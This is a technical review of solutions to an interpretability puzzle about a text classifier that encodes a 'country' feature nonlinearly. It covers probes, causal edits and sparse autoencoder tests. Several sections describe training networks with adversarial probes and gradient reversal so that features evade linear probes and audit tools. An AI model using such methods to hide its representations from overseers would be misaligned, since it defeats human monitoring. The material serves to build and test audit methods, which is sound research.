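One solver began by fitting two probes per feature at hidden 2, a linear one (logistic regression) and a nonlinear one (a small neural network). For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995, and their scores never differed by more than 0.001. For country, the linear probe scored 0.487 and the nonlinear one 0.987. The solver published label counts for 1,500 texts. On a balanced sample of that size, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.015, so 0.487 is indistinguishable from guessing.

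If country always equalled a simple combination of two other labels, such as food XOR person, the later layers could compute it from those two linear features without a separate encoding. To check for this, the solver compared country with the AND, OR and XOR of all 21 pairs of the other labels. The best of these 63 combinations agreed with country on 51.2% of texts, where chance would give about 50%.

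A plot of the leading principal components was more helpful. Texts that mention a country lay near the middle of the cloud and the others lay farther out, so the solver tried a series of readouts based on distance. The scores below are AUCs, except for the first, which is an accuracy.

| Readout of country at hidden 2 | Score |
|---|---|
| Nearest class average | 0.495 |
| Length of the activation (shorter means country) | 0.79 |
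| Quadratic probe on 2 principal components | 0.86 |
| Quadratic probe on 8 principal components | 0.973 |
| Quadratic probe on about 12 principal components | 0.99 |
| Squared position on the strongest quadratic axis | 0.944 |
| Squared position on the food axis | 0.976 |

The first readout assigns each text to the class whose average activation is nearer. The solver took its failure to mean that the country texts have no common centre, but the test couldn't have shown this. If m₁ is the average activation with a country and m₀ the average without, then

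‖x − m₀‖² − ‖x − m₁‖² = 2(m₁ − m₀)·x + ‖m₀‖² − ‖m₁‖².

The squared terms in x cancel and leave a weighted sum and a constant, so the rule is a linear probe with the same weights as difference-in-means. It would fail on a perfect bullseye too, because the two averages would be the same. A proper test of the solver's idea would have used the distance from m₁ alone.

Length did better because it is a nonlinear readout. Its raw AUC was 0.21 because country texts tend to have shorter activations, and reversing the rule gives 0.79. But length measures distance from the point where every unit is zero, and ReLU outputs are never negative, so the cloud lies to one side of that point instead of surrounding it. Length also adds up variation in all 64 units, much of which is related to other features.

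For the quadratic probe, the solver reduced each activation to eight principal components, added their squares and pairwise products as features, and fitted a logistic regression. This probe has 45 coefficients, far fewer than a quadratic probe on all 64 units. The AUC rose to 0.973.

The fitted coefficients also show the shape of the boundary. The coefficients of the squares and products form a symmetric matrix A, whose eigenvectors are the axes along which the quadratic score xᵀAx changes independently. A negative eigenvalue means the score for country falls as a text moves away from the middle along that axis. Seven of the eight eigenvalues were negative, and the largest in magnitude, −8.47, was more than three times the next largest. The score therefore depended mostly on one axis, and squaring a text's position on that axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

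The solver then compared this axis with the linear-probe directions for the other features. The axis's cosine similarity was 0.87 with food and 0.38 with number, the next highest. Squaring the food probe's projection gave an AUC of 0.976 for country, with small values indicating that a country is present. This AUC is slightly higher than the eight-component quadratic probe's, even though the food probe's weights were fitted only to food labels.

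A correlation between the two labels can't explain this, because mentions of a country are about equally common in texts without food (381 of 749) and texts with food (365 of 751).

### Magnitude on the food axis, or XOR with food

Another solver described country at this layer as an XOR with food. Both descriptions are correct and refer to the same geometry, although the XOR seems to contradict the failed search for Boolean combinations.

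Let u be a text's position on the food axis, measured from the middle of the cloud, and let f be +1 if the text mentions food and −1 if it doesn't. Food texts lie on the positive side, so f and u have the same sign and

f × u = |u|.

The solver who found the XOR took the direction that separates country texts from the rest within a food group, and multiplied each text's position along it by the sign of food. This raised linear-probe accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93. To the extent that this direction matches the food axis, the product is |u|, up to sign. A threshold on |u| gives the same boundary as a threshold on u², which the other solver used.

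As in the four-point code, the XOR has two inputs: which half of the axis a text lies in (here, whether it mentions food) and which side of that half's midpoint it lies on. The search over pairs of labels couldn't find this XOR because the second input is a property of the activation, not one of the eight labels. The XOR also doesn't make country depend on food, since each side of each half holds about a quarter of the texts.

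However, the linear probe's failure depends on about half of the texts mentioning food. As with the hand-wired fold, an auditor with a less balanced set of texts might report a moderate linear signal at a layer where the puzzle's own data show none.

One of the top prizewinners found a third description, a bullseye in two dimensions. Principal component analysis had shown only a shapeless blob, because it is based on overall spread, to which the other seven features also contribute. The prizewinner instead trained a probe that passed the values of the 64 units through a learned projection before predicting country. The probe was 94.7% accurate with a one-dimensional projection and 97.3% accurate with two dimensions, about the same as a probe on all 64 units (96.7%).

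On the two-dimensional plot, the country texts form four small clusters around the centre, and the others lie farther out. The angle around the centre predicts food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%. Projected onto a single axis, the country texts fall in a segment in the middle of a line, which is what the solvers who looked at one axis had found. Their description leaves out the role of sentiment, but adding the second dimension improves accuracy for country by less than three percentage points.

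### Where the linear copy goes

The solver who described the XOR also ran linear probes on the neighbouring layers. The probes' accuracy for country was 0.99 at hidden 1, 0.43 at hidden 2 and 0.96 at hidden 3. At hidden 2, their accuracy for every other feature was above 0.97, and a nonlinear probe recovered country with an accuracy of 0.96.

The accuracy of 0.43 is probably below 0.5 because accuracy is unstable on a folded code, as it was in the four-point example. The prizewinner found a similar figure, 0.445. A signal with its sign reversed could also lower accuracy this way, but that is unlikely because the AUC of 0.487 is close to chance.

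The prizewinner traced the loss to the ReLU at hidden 2. Just before it, a linear probe can still predict country well. Almost all of that signal is in 53 units whose values are negative for nearly every text. A linear probe was 98.1% accurate on those 53 units and 47.6% accurate on the other 11. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it deletes the linear copy.

The fold is already there before the ReLU. Classifying texts by distance from the centre of the bullseye was 93.1% accurate before the ReLU and 94.8% accurate after it. The values just before the ReLU are weighted sums of hidden 1 plus constants, and such sums can't create a fold. Hidden 1 must therefore contain country in both linear and folded forms, and only the folded form survives.

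Hidden 3 turns the fold back into a linear signal. Each of the 16 units there that matter most for country is zero on one side of a line across the plane of the bullseye, and on the other side its activation grows with distance from the line. The active sides face outward in different directions, so the sum of the units approximates distance from the centre. This is a two-dimensional version of the pair of ReLU units that compute |x| in the four-point code. Because the lines are unevenly spaced, the boundary is closer to an ellipse than a circle.

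### Whether the network uses the fold

These results show that a probe can read country from the fold. To test whether the network also uses the fold, the solver who described the XOR used Distributed Alignment Search, a method for learned interchange interventions. It isolated a single coordinate at hidden 2. Patching that coordinate from one text's activation into another's changed the network's output, so the later layers depend on it. As in the four-point code, however, an edit along the shared axis could easily change the answer about food as well.

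The prizewinner's edits separate the two by moving each text toward or away from the centre of the bullseye while keeping its angle and the other 62 dimensions unchanged. Inward moves flipped the network's answer about country in 82.1% of texts without a country, and outward moves flipped it in 99.2% of texts with one. The other seven answers changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases. The inward moves probably failed more often because they had to end inside a small region, while an outward move could end almost anywhere beyond it.

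A probe had chosen this plane, so the prizewinner also looked for the plane the network relies on. For each text, the gradient of the country output with respect to the 64 activations gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would change the output fastest. Two dimensions contained 97.3% of the variation in these gradients. Their overlap with the probe's plane was 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18. Runs of the probe from other random starts found planes with overlaps as low as 0.33, so a plane from which a probe can decode the feature isn't always the one the network relies on.

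The gradient method doesn't need a probe or labelled texts, but it does need the network to have an output for the feature. This network has one for country.

In a final check, the prizewinner set every text's position in the plane to the average position. Accuracy for country fell to 50.1%, and the prizewinner concluded that no usable copy of country remains elsewhere. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports. The average position should lie near the centre of the bullseye, where the network predicts "country", so the edit pushes the network strongly towards that answer on every text. A weak copy elsewhere might not be enough to change the answer. Fixing the position near the boundary would be a better test.

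### How the fold got there

The solver who found the food axis concluded that the network had put two features on one axis to save space. Most of the evidence is against this conjecture.

Hidden 2 has 64 units for eight features. Of these, 53 are at zero for nearly every text, which leaves plenty of unused room, and even the remaining 11 outnumber the features. The later layers must also be able to get food from somewhere other than the shared axis. When the prizewinner fixed every text at the same point in the plane, accuracy on the other seven features, including food, fell by at most about two percentage points.

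A rebuilt network provides a more direct comparison. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a* reports training a five-layer classifier on the same task, with three of the 64 channels at hidden 2 confined to a sphere or a helix. The first round of training optimized only accuracy on the eight labels. A linear probe at hidden 2 then read country with an AUC of 0.9996 in the sphere version and 0.9997 in the helix version. Training for the task alone therefore left country linear there, even though the layer had less freedom than an ordinary one. These are only two related networks, and another run might turn out differently, but neither suggests that the task itself favours a fold.

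The prizewinner suspects that someone trained the network to defeat a linear probe at exactly this layer, which would explain why the linear copy disappears at hidden 2 and returns right after. But BlueDot's puzzle page describes the training only as teaching a model to predict eight features at once, which doesn't settle whether the suspicion is right. Rebuilding the fold is also harder than it might sound. The solver who described the XOR tried matching the class averages, but a linear trace remained. Pushing harder with an opposing probe ruined the whole layer.

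The fold's origin affects what we can infer from the puzzle about other models. If the network had learned the fold to save space, similar folds would probably be common in models with limited space. If the builder forced it, the puzzle is still a good test case, but it isn't evidence of how often such codes arise.

### How much help the solvers had

The puzzle is easier than an ordinary audit. Solvers knew the layer and the names of all eight features, had labelled texts for each, and knew that exactly one feature was nonlinear. They could complete the first task by fitting eight linear probes and picking the feature with the lowest score. Country is also one of the network's outputs, and hidden 2 is the only route from the text to those outputs, so hidden 2 had to contain information about country. Solvers therefore could not reasonably take a linear AUC of 0.487 as proof that the information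 was absent. An auditor looking for a feature that the model does not output could not assume that the information was there.

The linear probe fails at hidden 2 after the ReLU, but it succeeds one layer earlier, one layer later, and on hidden 2's values just before the ReLU. Routine linear probing of every layer would have found the country feature. It would not have shown how hidden 2 encodes that feature, which matters to someone who wants to monitor or edit the network there.

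The list of correct submissions doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the people who tried and failed. The submitters could also look at a plot and change their approach, so the list doesn't measure how well any fixed tool performs. The quadratic probe's result comes closer to such a measurement. With 45 coefficients and no information about the food axis, the probe found country at the one layer where the linear probe could not. An auditor could run it by default beside a linear probe at every layer of a network this small.

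## Classifiers trained to store a feature on a chosen shape

The third task in BlueDot's puzzle was to train a model with an even stranger representation than the original. Several entrants chose a shape and trained a network to store a feature on it. They tried a sphere, a helix, a ring and a pair of disks, and one entrant put each country at its real latitude and longitude on a globe. In principle, such a model is a better test for audit tools than the puzzle's own network, because its builder knows the form of the encoding and which channels should hold it. The evidence so far comes from individual write-ups that have not been peer reviewed. They all use the same small architecture and generally report one trained model per design.

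### A sphere and a helix in three channels

The most detailed write-up describes a classifier that stores country at hidden 2, the same layer as the original puzzle. In the sphere version, the classifier is trained to place texts that mention a country on an inner shell and all other texts on an outer shell with the same centre. Both classes cover every direction, and each shell's projection onto any line is symmetric around the centre. A linear probe therefore can't separate the classes, and every linear score has an AUC of 0.5.

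In the helix version, both classes follow a curve that winds like a spring, with country texts close to the curve and the others farther from it. The two classes have the same average position, so a linear predictor fails here too. The helix should also be harder for the quadratic probe that solved the puzzle, because squared distance from a fixed centre is a degree-2 formula and distance from the nearest point on a coil is not. The builder first tried a helix with three turns, but the later layers didn't decode it reliably, so the final version has one.

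The labels record whether a text mentions a country, but not its position on the shape, so the builder specified only where each class as a whole should lie, and training determined the position of each text. This took five stages. Each table cell gives the result for the sphere first, then the helix.

| Stage | Code readout AUC | Linear probe AUC | Edit effect | Mean task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
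| 1. Reserve three channels | 0.2021 / 0.1182 | 0.9996 / 0.9997 | 0.0187 / 0.0357 | 0.9975 / 0.9963 |
| 2. Spread the codes | 0.5585 / 0.3095 | 0.9993 / 0.9994 | 0.0206 / 0.0368 | 0.9974 / 0.9975 |
| 3. Place the classes | 0.9998 / 0.9996 | 0.9998 / 0.9997 | 0.0188 / 0.0389 | 0.9962 / 0.9949 |
| 4. Make the network use the code, reduce linear access | 0.9997 / 0.9940 | 0.5743 / 0.6710 | 3.08 / 1.90 | 0.9799 / 0.9739 |
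| 5. Clean the other channels | 0.9997 / 0.9927 | 0.6204 / 0.5992 | 3.50 / 2.69 | 0.9674 / 0.9576 |

The code readout uses only the distance from the centre or the coil in the three reserved channels, and treats a short distance as a sign that the text mentions a country. The linear probe uses all 64 channels. To measure the edit effect, the builder inserts a code from the country part of the shape, then one from the other part, and compares the network's country outputs while holding the other 61 channels fixed. The output is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds that the text mentions a country. An effect of 0.0188 would raise a probability of 50% to about 50.5%, and an effect of 3.08 could raise 18% to 82%.

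In the first stage, the builder forced the three channels onto the shape and trained the network only on its eight labels. The network still did its task well, and the edits hardly changed its output. The builder correctly concluded from the low readout scores, 0.20 and 0.12, that country did not yet follow the intended arrangement. But scores this far below 0.5 still carry a signal, and reversing its sign gives AUCs of 0.80 and 0.88. The channels therefore already held a good deal of information about country, with the country texts on the outer side, though the later layers seem to have made almost no use of it.

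Unused information of this kind is common. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained recurrent networks on synthetic strings and found that they encoded properties their task did not need. Probes recovered such a property with accuracy well above chance, even when it was random noise.

A network can satisfy the first stage's constraint by placing nearly every text on one patch of the sphere. To prevent this, the builder added a training term that matches the texts in each batch to points spread over the whole shape. Every point must be matched, so the term heavily penalizes clustered codes for their distance from the far points. A measure of evenness rose from 0.80 to 0.999 for the sphere and from 0.66 to 0.994 for the helix. The matching ignores the labels, so it did not push the country texts toward the inside.

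The third stage matched each class separately to its own part of the shape and pulled each text toward the right distance. The shape was now almost perfect, with readout AUCs of 0.9998 and 0.9996. But a linear probe did just as well, and the edits had no more effect than before. The remaining 61 channels also identified country almost perfectly on their own. The later layers could easily read the feature from those channels, so nothing in training rewarded the network for reading the sphere.

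A probe could read the sphere, but editing it had no effect. The same was true of the tokens:x dimension in the compiled letter-counting model, which a probe could read perfectly.

Testing audit tools on the stage-three sphere would produce wrong scores even without the leftover linear copy. A tool that found the two shells would get credit for a structure the network ignores, and a causal method that correctly reported no dependence on the three channels would be marked wrong.

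### Making the network use the code

In the fourth stage, the builder also edited the three channels during training to make the later layers depend on the code, and rewarded the network when its country output matched the edit and its other seven outputs didn't change. A separate step trained only the layers after hidden 2 to predict country from the code. In half of this step, the builder set the other 61 channels to their batch averages, which carry no information about any single text.

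To make country harder to read out linearly, the builder trained a linear probe for country alongside the network as an adversary. With gradient reversal, each update improves the probe's weights but changes the earlier layers to make its prediction worse. The builder also penalised the squared correlation between country and each channel, in case the probe missed a trace confined to a few channels.

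After this stage, the sphere's linear-probe AUC fell to 0.574 and its edit effect rose to 3.08, while the code readout barely changed. The helix did less well, with a linear-probe AUC of 0.671 and a drop in evenness from 0.995 to 0.751. If evenness runs from 0 to 1, an even spread over about 11 of the 24 measured positions along the coil would give the same value.

In the last stage, the builder added a second adversary that reads only the 61 other channels. For the helix, the AUC of a linear probe on those channels fell from 0.607 to 0.568. For the sphere, it hardly changed, going from 0.576 to 0.573, although the write-up describes it as rising, which contradicts its own table. The AUC of the linear probe on the sphere's whole layer did rise, from 0.574 to 0.620. With only one model per stage, this increase could be ordinary variation between training runs.

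These changes reduced the network's performance on its other features. Country's AUC was still 0.9996 for the sphere and 0.9949 for the helix at the end. Assuming the mean task AUC covers all eight labels, the average for the other seven fell after stage three from 0.996 to 0.963 for the sphere, and from 0.994 to 0.952 for the helix. The builder describes task performance as preserved, which is fair for country, but for the other labels the average share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order rose more than eightfold in both models.

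The fourth stage made several changes at once, so it is unclear which of them lowered the mean task AUC. The fifth stage is more informative because it added only the pressure on the 61 channels. Mean task AUC fell by a further 0.013 for the sphere and 0.016 for the helix.

This kind of conflict is expected. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) explains that making a representation uninformative about an attribute can conflict with low task error, and that adversarial training may leave some information about the attribute behind, especially if the adversary is weak or the attribute correlates with what the model has to predict. Here, country is itself one of the prediction targets. Still, accuracy need not drop much. The original puzzle's network is accurate on every feature, yet its linear AUC for country at hidden 2 is lower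 than that of any sphere or helix model.

### Whether the trained networks rely on the shape

Training had rewarded the edit effect directly, so by the end it was a somewhat circular measure. The builder therefore froze the final models and ran several causal checks on held-out texts.

To ablate the code, the builder set its three channels to zero. Country's AUC fell to 0.532 for the sphere and 0.565 for the helix, so the rest of the layer supplied very little that the network could use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier method based on the same principle, amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has identified and measures the change in behaviour. That work found that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

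Using AUC avoids the weakness of the similar check on the puzzle's network, which measured accuracy. A uniform push toward one answer can change accuracy but not the order of the outputs, so AUC would usually still reveal a usable copy of the feature elsewhere.

In the replacement check, inserting a country code instead of a non-country code changed the country logit by 3.50 for the sphere and 2.69 for the helix, respectively 73 and 47 times the average change in the other outputs. The edits were therefore far more specific than steering along a shared axis, which changed two features at once in the four-point code.

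The swap check exchanged codes between texts that mention a country and texts that don't. It is the most convincing check because the codes come from the network rather than from the builder's formula for the shape. The country logit shifted by 4.44 for the sphere and 7.19 for the helix, respectively 92 and 128 times the shift in the other outputs. If the swap and replacement figures are on the same scale, the helix classifier responds far more strongly to its own codes than to artificial ones. This is likely because its codes cover the helix unevenly, so many of the artificial points must fall where the network seldom places a text.

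The builder also moved the code in steps from the country distance to the other distance, keeping its direction from the centre and its position along the coil fixed. The country logit fell at every step in both models. This shows that the later layers respond to distance itself, at least along the path tested.

*Parasite Features* (2026) describes features that pass the usual causal test without being a faithful account of the network. In these cases, one direction separates two groups of activations and another changes the output, with only a spurious connection between them. This is less of a concern when the builder fixes the channels in advance, because no search can combine such a pair afterwards. But training a network to respond as intended to edits could still create a pathway that does so and matters little for ordinary texts. The ablation is good evidence against that here, since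 removing the code left the networks almost unable to identify country.

Edits can also change a model's answer where probes recover little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. A builder who relies only on edits might therefore certify a location that affects the answer but does not hold the planted variable in readable form.

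### The ring and its linear shadow

The solver who described the puzzle's fold as an XOR trained a classifier to store sentiment as a ring. Texts with the feature lie on a circle, and the others lie at its centre. Positions around the circle are independent of every label, so the average position of the texts on the circle is also its centre. In the trained model, the radius was about 0.87 for texts with the feature and 0.02 for the others.

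The ring is stored in two reserved dimensions of the difference between hidden 3 and hidden 2, not in any single layer. The final layer doesn't use those dimensions when it predicts the other features. A linear probe on them scored 0.32. If this is an accuracy, it is another case of the instability seen in the four-point code, not a reversed signal.

The encoding is invisible to linear tools only in the two reserved dimensions, though the write-up describes it as invisible to them at every step. It also reports that a linear probe can read sentiment at every hidden layer and from the full 64-dimensional difference. An auditor who probed whole layers would find sentiment immediately and have no reason to look for a ring.

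The builder also tried putting the ring directly into hidden 2, alongside everything else in that layer. Training pushed the average activations of the two sentiment classes together to remove any linear trace. The ring formed, and its radius identified sentiment with a score of 0.98, but a linear probe on the full layer still scored 0.93. The same solver's attempt to rebuild the puzzle's fold had the same problem.

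Matching averages can fail like this because a small difference may still be easy to detect. Suppose one channel averages 0.02 higher for texts with the feature, and its values within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. A penalty on the squared difference in averages is only 0.0004, but the channel alone has an AUC of 0.92. As the ring's builder notes, a probe that rescales each channel first will find such a trace. The sphere's correlation penalty would catch it too, because correlation does not depend on a channel's scale. This may partly explain why the sphere's linear trace shrank so much further, though the two models store different features and their training differs in many other ways.

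### Two disks that became a cloud

The solver who found the food axis reserved two dimensions for country and trained the network against a linear adversary. The solver didn't prescribe a shape, and the country texts formed two separate patches with a band of other texts between them. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.519 and a nonlinear probe 0.974, and the network got each of the eight features right at least 94.9% of the time. The solver said the adversary targeted the two reserved dimensions, so the low linear score doesn't rule out a copy of the country feature elsewhere in the layer.

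The solver then added a term that pulled the country texts toward two disks, but the texts collapsed into a single cloud. The nonlinear AUC was again 0.974 and accuracy for country was 94.8%, but the linear AUC rose to 0.650. The solver concluded that the network probably could not do its task, avoid the linear probe and form the disks all at once.

The first run makes this doubtful, because two patches with a gap between them are already close to two disks. The solver's other explanation is more likely: the two disks pulled on every text with equal force. If the penalty on a text at position x is its squared distance from disks centred at −a and +a, then

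(x − a)² + (x + a)² = 2x² + 2a²,

which is smallest at x = 0, halfway between the disks. A penalty like this asks for one cloud in the middle, so the failure may come from the training term and not from any limit on the network. The sphere's builder avoided the problem by requiring every part of the shape to receive some texts. The same method might well have produced the disks.

### A code spread over eight lockers

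The prizewinner who found the bullseye chose a conjunctive code instead of a curved one. Three other features (question, number and colour) together select one of eight channels. The selected channel stores whether the text mentions a country, its partner stores the opposite value, and the rest stay neutral. The classifier can therefore store the mention of a country in different channels for different texts.

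The network classified country correctly 98.9% of the time and every feature at least 94.5% of the time, so removing most of the linear signal reduced its accuracy only slightly. A linear probe on all 64 channels was 63.6% accurate. Rewriting the selected pair of lockers flipped the country answer in 94.5% of cases, and setting all eight to neutral reduced accuracy to 50.3%. However, rewriting a pair that the address had not selected flipped the answer 28.7% of the time, so the later layers don't follow the address perfectly.

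A quadratic probe read the code with about 99% accuracy, despite the code's elaborate design. The likely reason is that two addresses share each pair of lockers, and the pair has opposite meanings for the two addresses. The probe can multiply the difference between the two lockers by an address feature that distinguishes the two meanings. The neutral pairs have a difference of zero, so adding these products over all the pairs gives the answer. More lockers would make the code look more complicated but would not raise the degree of the polynomial needed to read it.

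### Checking that the copy is gone

An adversary's failure at the end of training is weak evidence that the information is gone. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) used gradient reversal to remove personal attributes from text representations. In one case the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%. The adversary had to train on a representation that kept changing, while the new classifier could train on a fixed one. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) draws a practical rule from this work, which is to freeze the representation, continue training the adversary, and claim removal only if the adversary still fails.

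For planted shapes, the new probe also has to be nonlinear. Both of the sphere's adversaries have a single layer, so training could have put a second nonlinear code for country in the other 61 channels. Early versions of the locker model had such copies, and its builder had to train more adversaries to remove them. In the final version, a nonlinear probe on the 56 channels outside the lockers was 66.6% accurate. The sphere's ablation result shows that the network makes little use of any second copy of country, but a nonlinear audit tool could still read one and appear to have found the sphere. Before crediting a tool with finding the shape, a builder should therefore fit a nonlinear probe to the frozen channels outside it and publish that score beside the readout from the shape.

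A narrower layer might leave less irrelevant information to remove. When *Probing the Probing Paradigm* reduced the size of its networks' hidden states, probes recovered less of the irrelevant information, while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same. In these classifiers, as in the puzzle's network, hidden 2 is far wider than necessary for the eight features.

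## Sparse dictionaries tested on data with known structure

Unlike the probes that found the country feature in BlueDot's puzzle, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled texts, so it appeals to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. But it is trained only to reconstruct the activations from a few latents, which may not produce a latent for the feature the auditor cares about. Synthetic data allow a direct test of this, because an experimenter can generate the activations by a known procedure without training a network first.

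### What the autoencoder computes

For an activation a, a standard sparse autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder, in the first line, turns the activation into a list f of latent strengths, none of which can be negative. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each strength by that latent's direction (a column of W_dec) and adds the results to a constant vector. Training minimises

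‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where λ sets the price of using latents. The directions usually have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and long directions. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

The encoder therefore determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what it contributes. Training ties the two together only through the reconstruction.

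### The four points in a dictionary

In the four-point code, feature A depends on the sign of x and feature B on its distance from zero. Two latents with directions +1 and −1 reconstruct every input perfectly, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

| x | A | B | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | no | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | no | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
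| +3 | yes | no | 3 | 0 | 3 |

ReLU(x) fires exactly when A is present, and ReLU(−x) fires exactly when A is absent. An auditor who labels latents by the inputs on which they fire would call them "A" and "not A". Both labels are correct, but neither mentions B. B is present in half of the inputs on which each latent fires, so the on/off pattern carries no information about B.

The strengths of the two latents do carry B, because they sum to |x| and a threshold at 2 on that sum recovers B without error. A linear probe fitted to the latents therefore finds a feature that a linear probe on the activation misses completely, since the two ReLUs have already supplied the nonlinearity. One latent isn't enough, as the strength of ReLU(x) alone has an AUC of 0.375 as a score for B, or 0.625 with the sign reversed.

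More latents would not produce one that fires exactly for B. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a threshold, so its on/off state is a linear classifier, and no linear classifier separates B. Whether a TopK latent fires also depends on the other latents' scores, so it is less restricted. With k = 1, a latent with a constant score of 2 would outscore both x and −x at exactly −1 and +1. But it would contribute the same output at both points, and the best shared output, 0, is off by 1 at each. The pair of sign latents reconstructs both points exactly, so training for reconstruction does not favor keeping the latent for B.

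For a given x, the strength that minimises the loss is |x| − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. When the penalty λ reaches 2, neither latent fires at −1 or +1, and they fire only at −3 and +3. B can then be read from whether either latent fires, but the autoencoder reconstructs the data less accurately than it does with a lighter penalty.

A dictionary can fail an auditor in three ways. The feature may be encoded only in how strongly a latent activates, as in the example, or it may be missing from every latent, or it may be spread across many. Each problem needs a different remedy, and most of the synthetic experiments concern missing or shared features.

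### A factor that correlations do not show

An autoencoder without the ReLU can miss a factor even when the factor has its own direction. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, constructed data where this happens. In slightly changed notation, each data point in d dimensions is

x = r u/√d + S(s v/√d + z).

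Here u and v are fixed random directions, z is noise, and r and s are the strengths of two hidden factors. The matrix S shrinks the data along v until their variance in that direction equals that of noise alone. The two strengths are uncorrelated, so the average of rs is zero, but they are not independent, because the average of rᵏs is nonzero for some higher power k. The covariance of the data therefore reveals u but gives no information about v.

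The four points fit this recipe. Let r be −3, −1, +1 or +3, and let s be −1 when B is present and +1 when it is absent. The average of rs is 0 and the average of r²s is 4. These data hold the folded code along u and a linear copy of B along v. Methods that use only covariance, such as principal component analysis (PCA), cannot detect the copy. A linear probe trained with labels for B can, because the two classes have different means along v. A probe that found this direction would reach an AUC of about 0.92.

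A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit learns the leading principal component, which is u, and misses v. Conde Mendes and colleagues prove that a nonlinear autoencoder with one hidden unit can learn both. But the nonlinearity has to suit the data. ReLU can find v when the lowest power that works is 2, though not for every distribution of the strengths, and it fails when that power is 3. Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, fails when the power is 2 and can find v when it is 3.

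"Recovery" here means only that the unit's single weight vector overlaps with v by more than chance, not that each factor gets its own latent. Still, the linear autoencoder has lower reconstruction error on new data, so anyone choosing between the two by that measure would pick the one that missed the factor.

### Linear features that dictionaries miss

Failures also occur when every planted feature is an ordinary direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations with 768 entries from 16,384 planted features in four steps:

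1. They draw a random number for each feature, with some correlation between features, and switch the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make some features common and others rare, with probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005.
2. They draw a positive strength for each feature that is on, typically between 4 and 5.
3. They apply a hierarchy to about two thirds of the features. A "golden retriever" feature, for instance, can be on only if "dog" is on, its strength rises and falls with that of "dog", and sibling features exclude one another.
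4. They multiply each strength by the feature's fixed direction and add everything up, along with a constant vector.

On average, 34 features are active at once. Every feature is linear by construction because it adds a multiple of its own vector. The hierarchy affects when features occur and how strongly, but does not change their directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples. They paired each latent with the planted feature nearest to it in direction and counted the latent as firing whenever its strength was above zero. They then computed F1, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. The best design, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached about 0.88. In this design, the first few latents must be able to reconstruct the activation on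 their own. Logistic regression probes trained with labels averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, with an AUC of 0.9999.

The F1 figure understates how much the dictionary misses. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least 12,288 features have no latent of their own, and an average over latents doesn't count them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a narrow dictionary because they expect real models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. The feature an auditor is looking for may therefore be absent from the dictionary.

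Reconstruction error was again a poor measure of how well a dictionary found the features. Matching pursuit, a design that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on finding the features. When the same features had to fit into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its latents became worse.

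Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the autoencoders and their training, not in the assumption that features are directions. That must be right for these data, because the assumption holds exactly. The benchmark contains no nonlinear codes, so it can't measure how much they add to the failures seen in real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso name curved structures as a future extension and expect them to be hard to score.

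### New combinations of familiar features

Linear features can also be hard to read when they appear in unfamiliar combinations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes and sparse autoencoders on this problem. A small worked example, not from their paper, shows how a perfect probe can fail.

Three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Their strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ lie between 0 and 1. The task is to decide whether z₁ exceeds 0.5. In the training data, feature 2 always appears with either feature 1 or feature 3, and features 1 and 3 never appear together.

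The probe gives an activation (p, q) the score p + q/√3 and tests whether z₁ exceeds 0.5 by checking whether the score does. The score equals z₁ on training inputs with features 1 and 2, and −z₃ on those with features 2 and 3, so the probe is right on every training input. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the score becomes z₁ − z₃. If z₁ is 0.9 and z₃ is 0.6, the score is 0.3 and the probe wrongly outputs no. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, accuracy falls from 100% on the training inputs to 62.5% on inputs with features 1 and 3.

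The activation still determines z₁, because each pair of features occupies its own third of the plane. A decoder that first identifies which pair is present can recover z₁ exactly. Wherever feature 1 can be present, z₁ equals p + |q|/√3, which a single ReLU of a weighted sum can't compute. So a dictionary with one standard encoder unit per feature would give imperfect strengths even if its three directions were correct.

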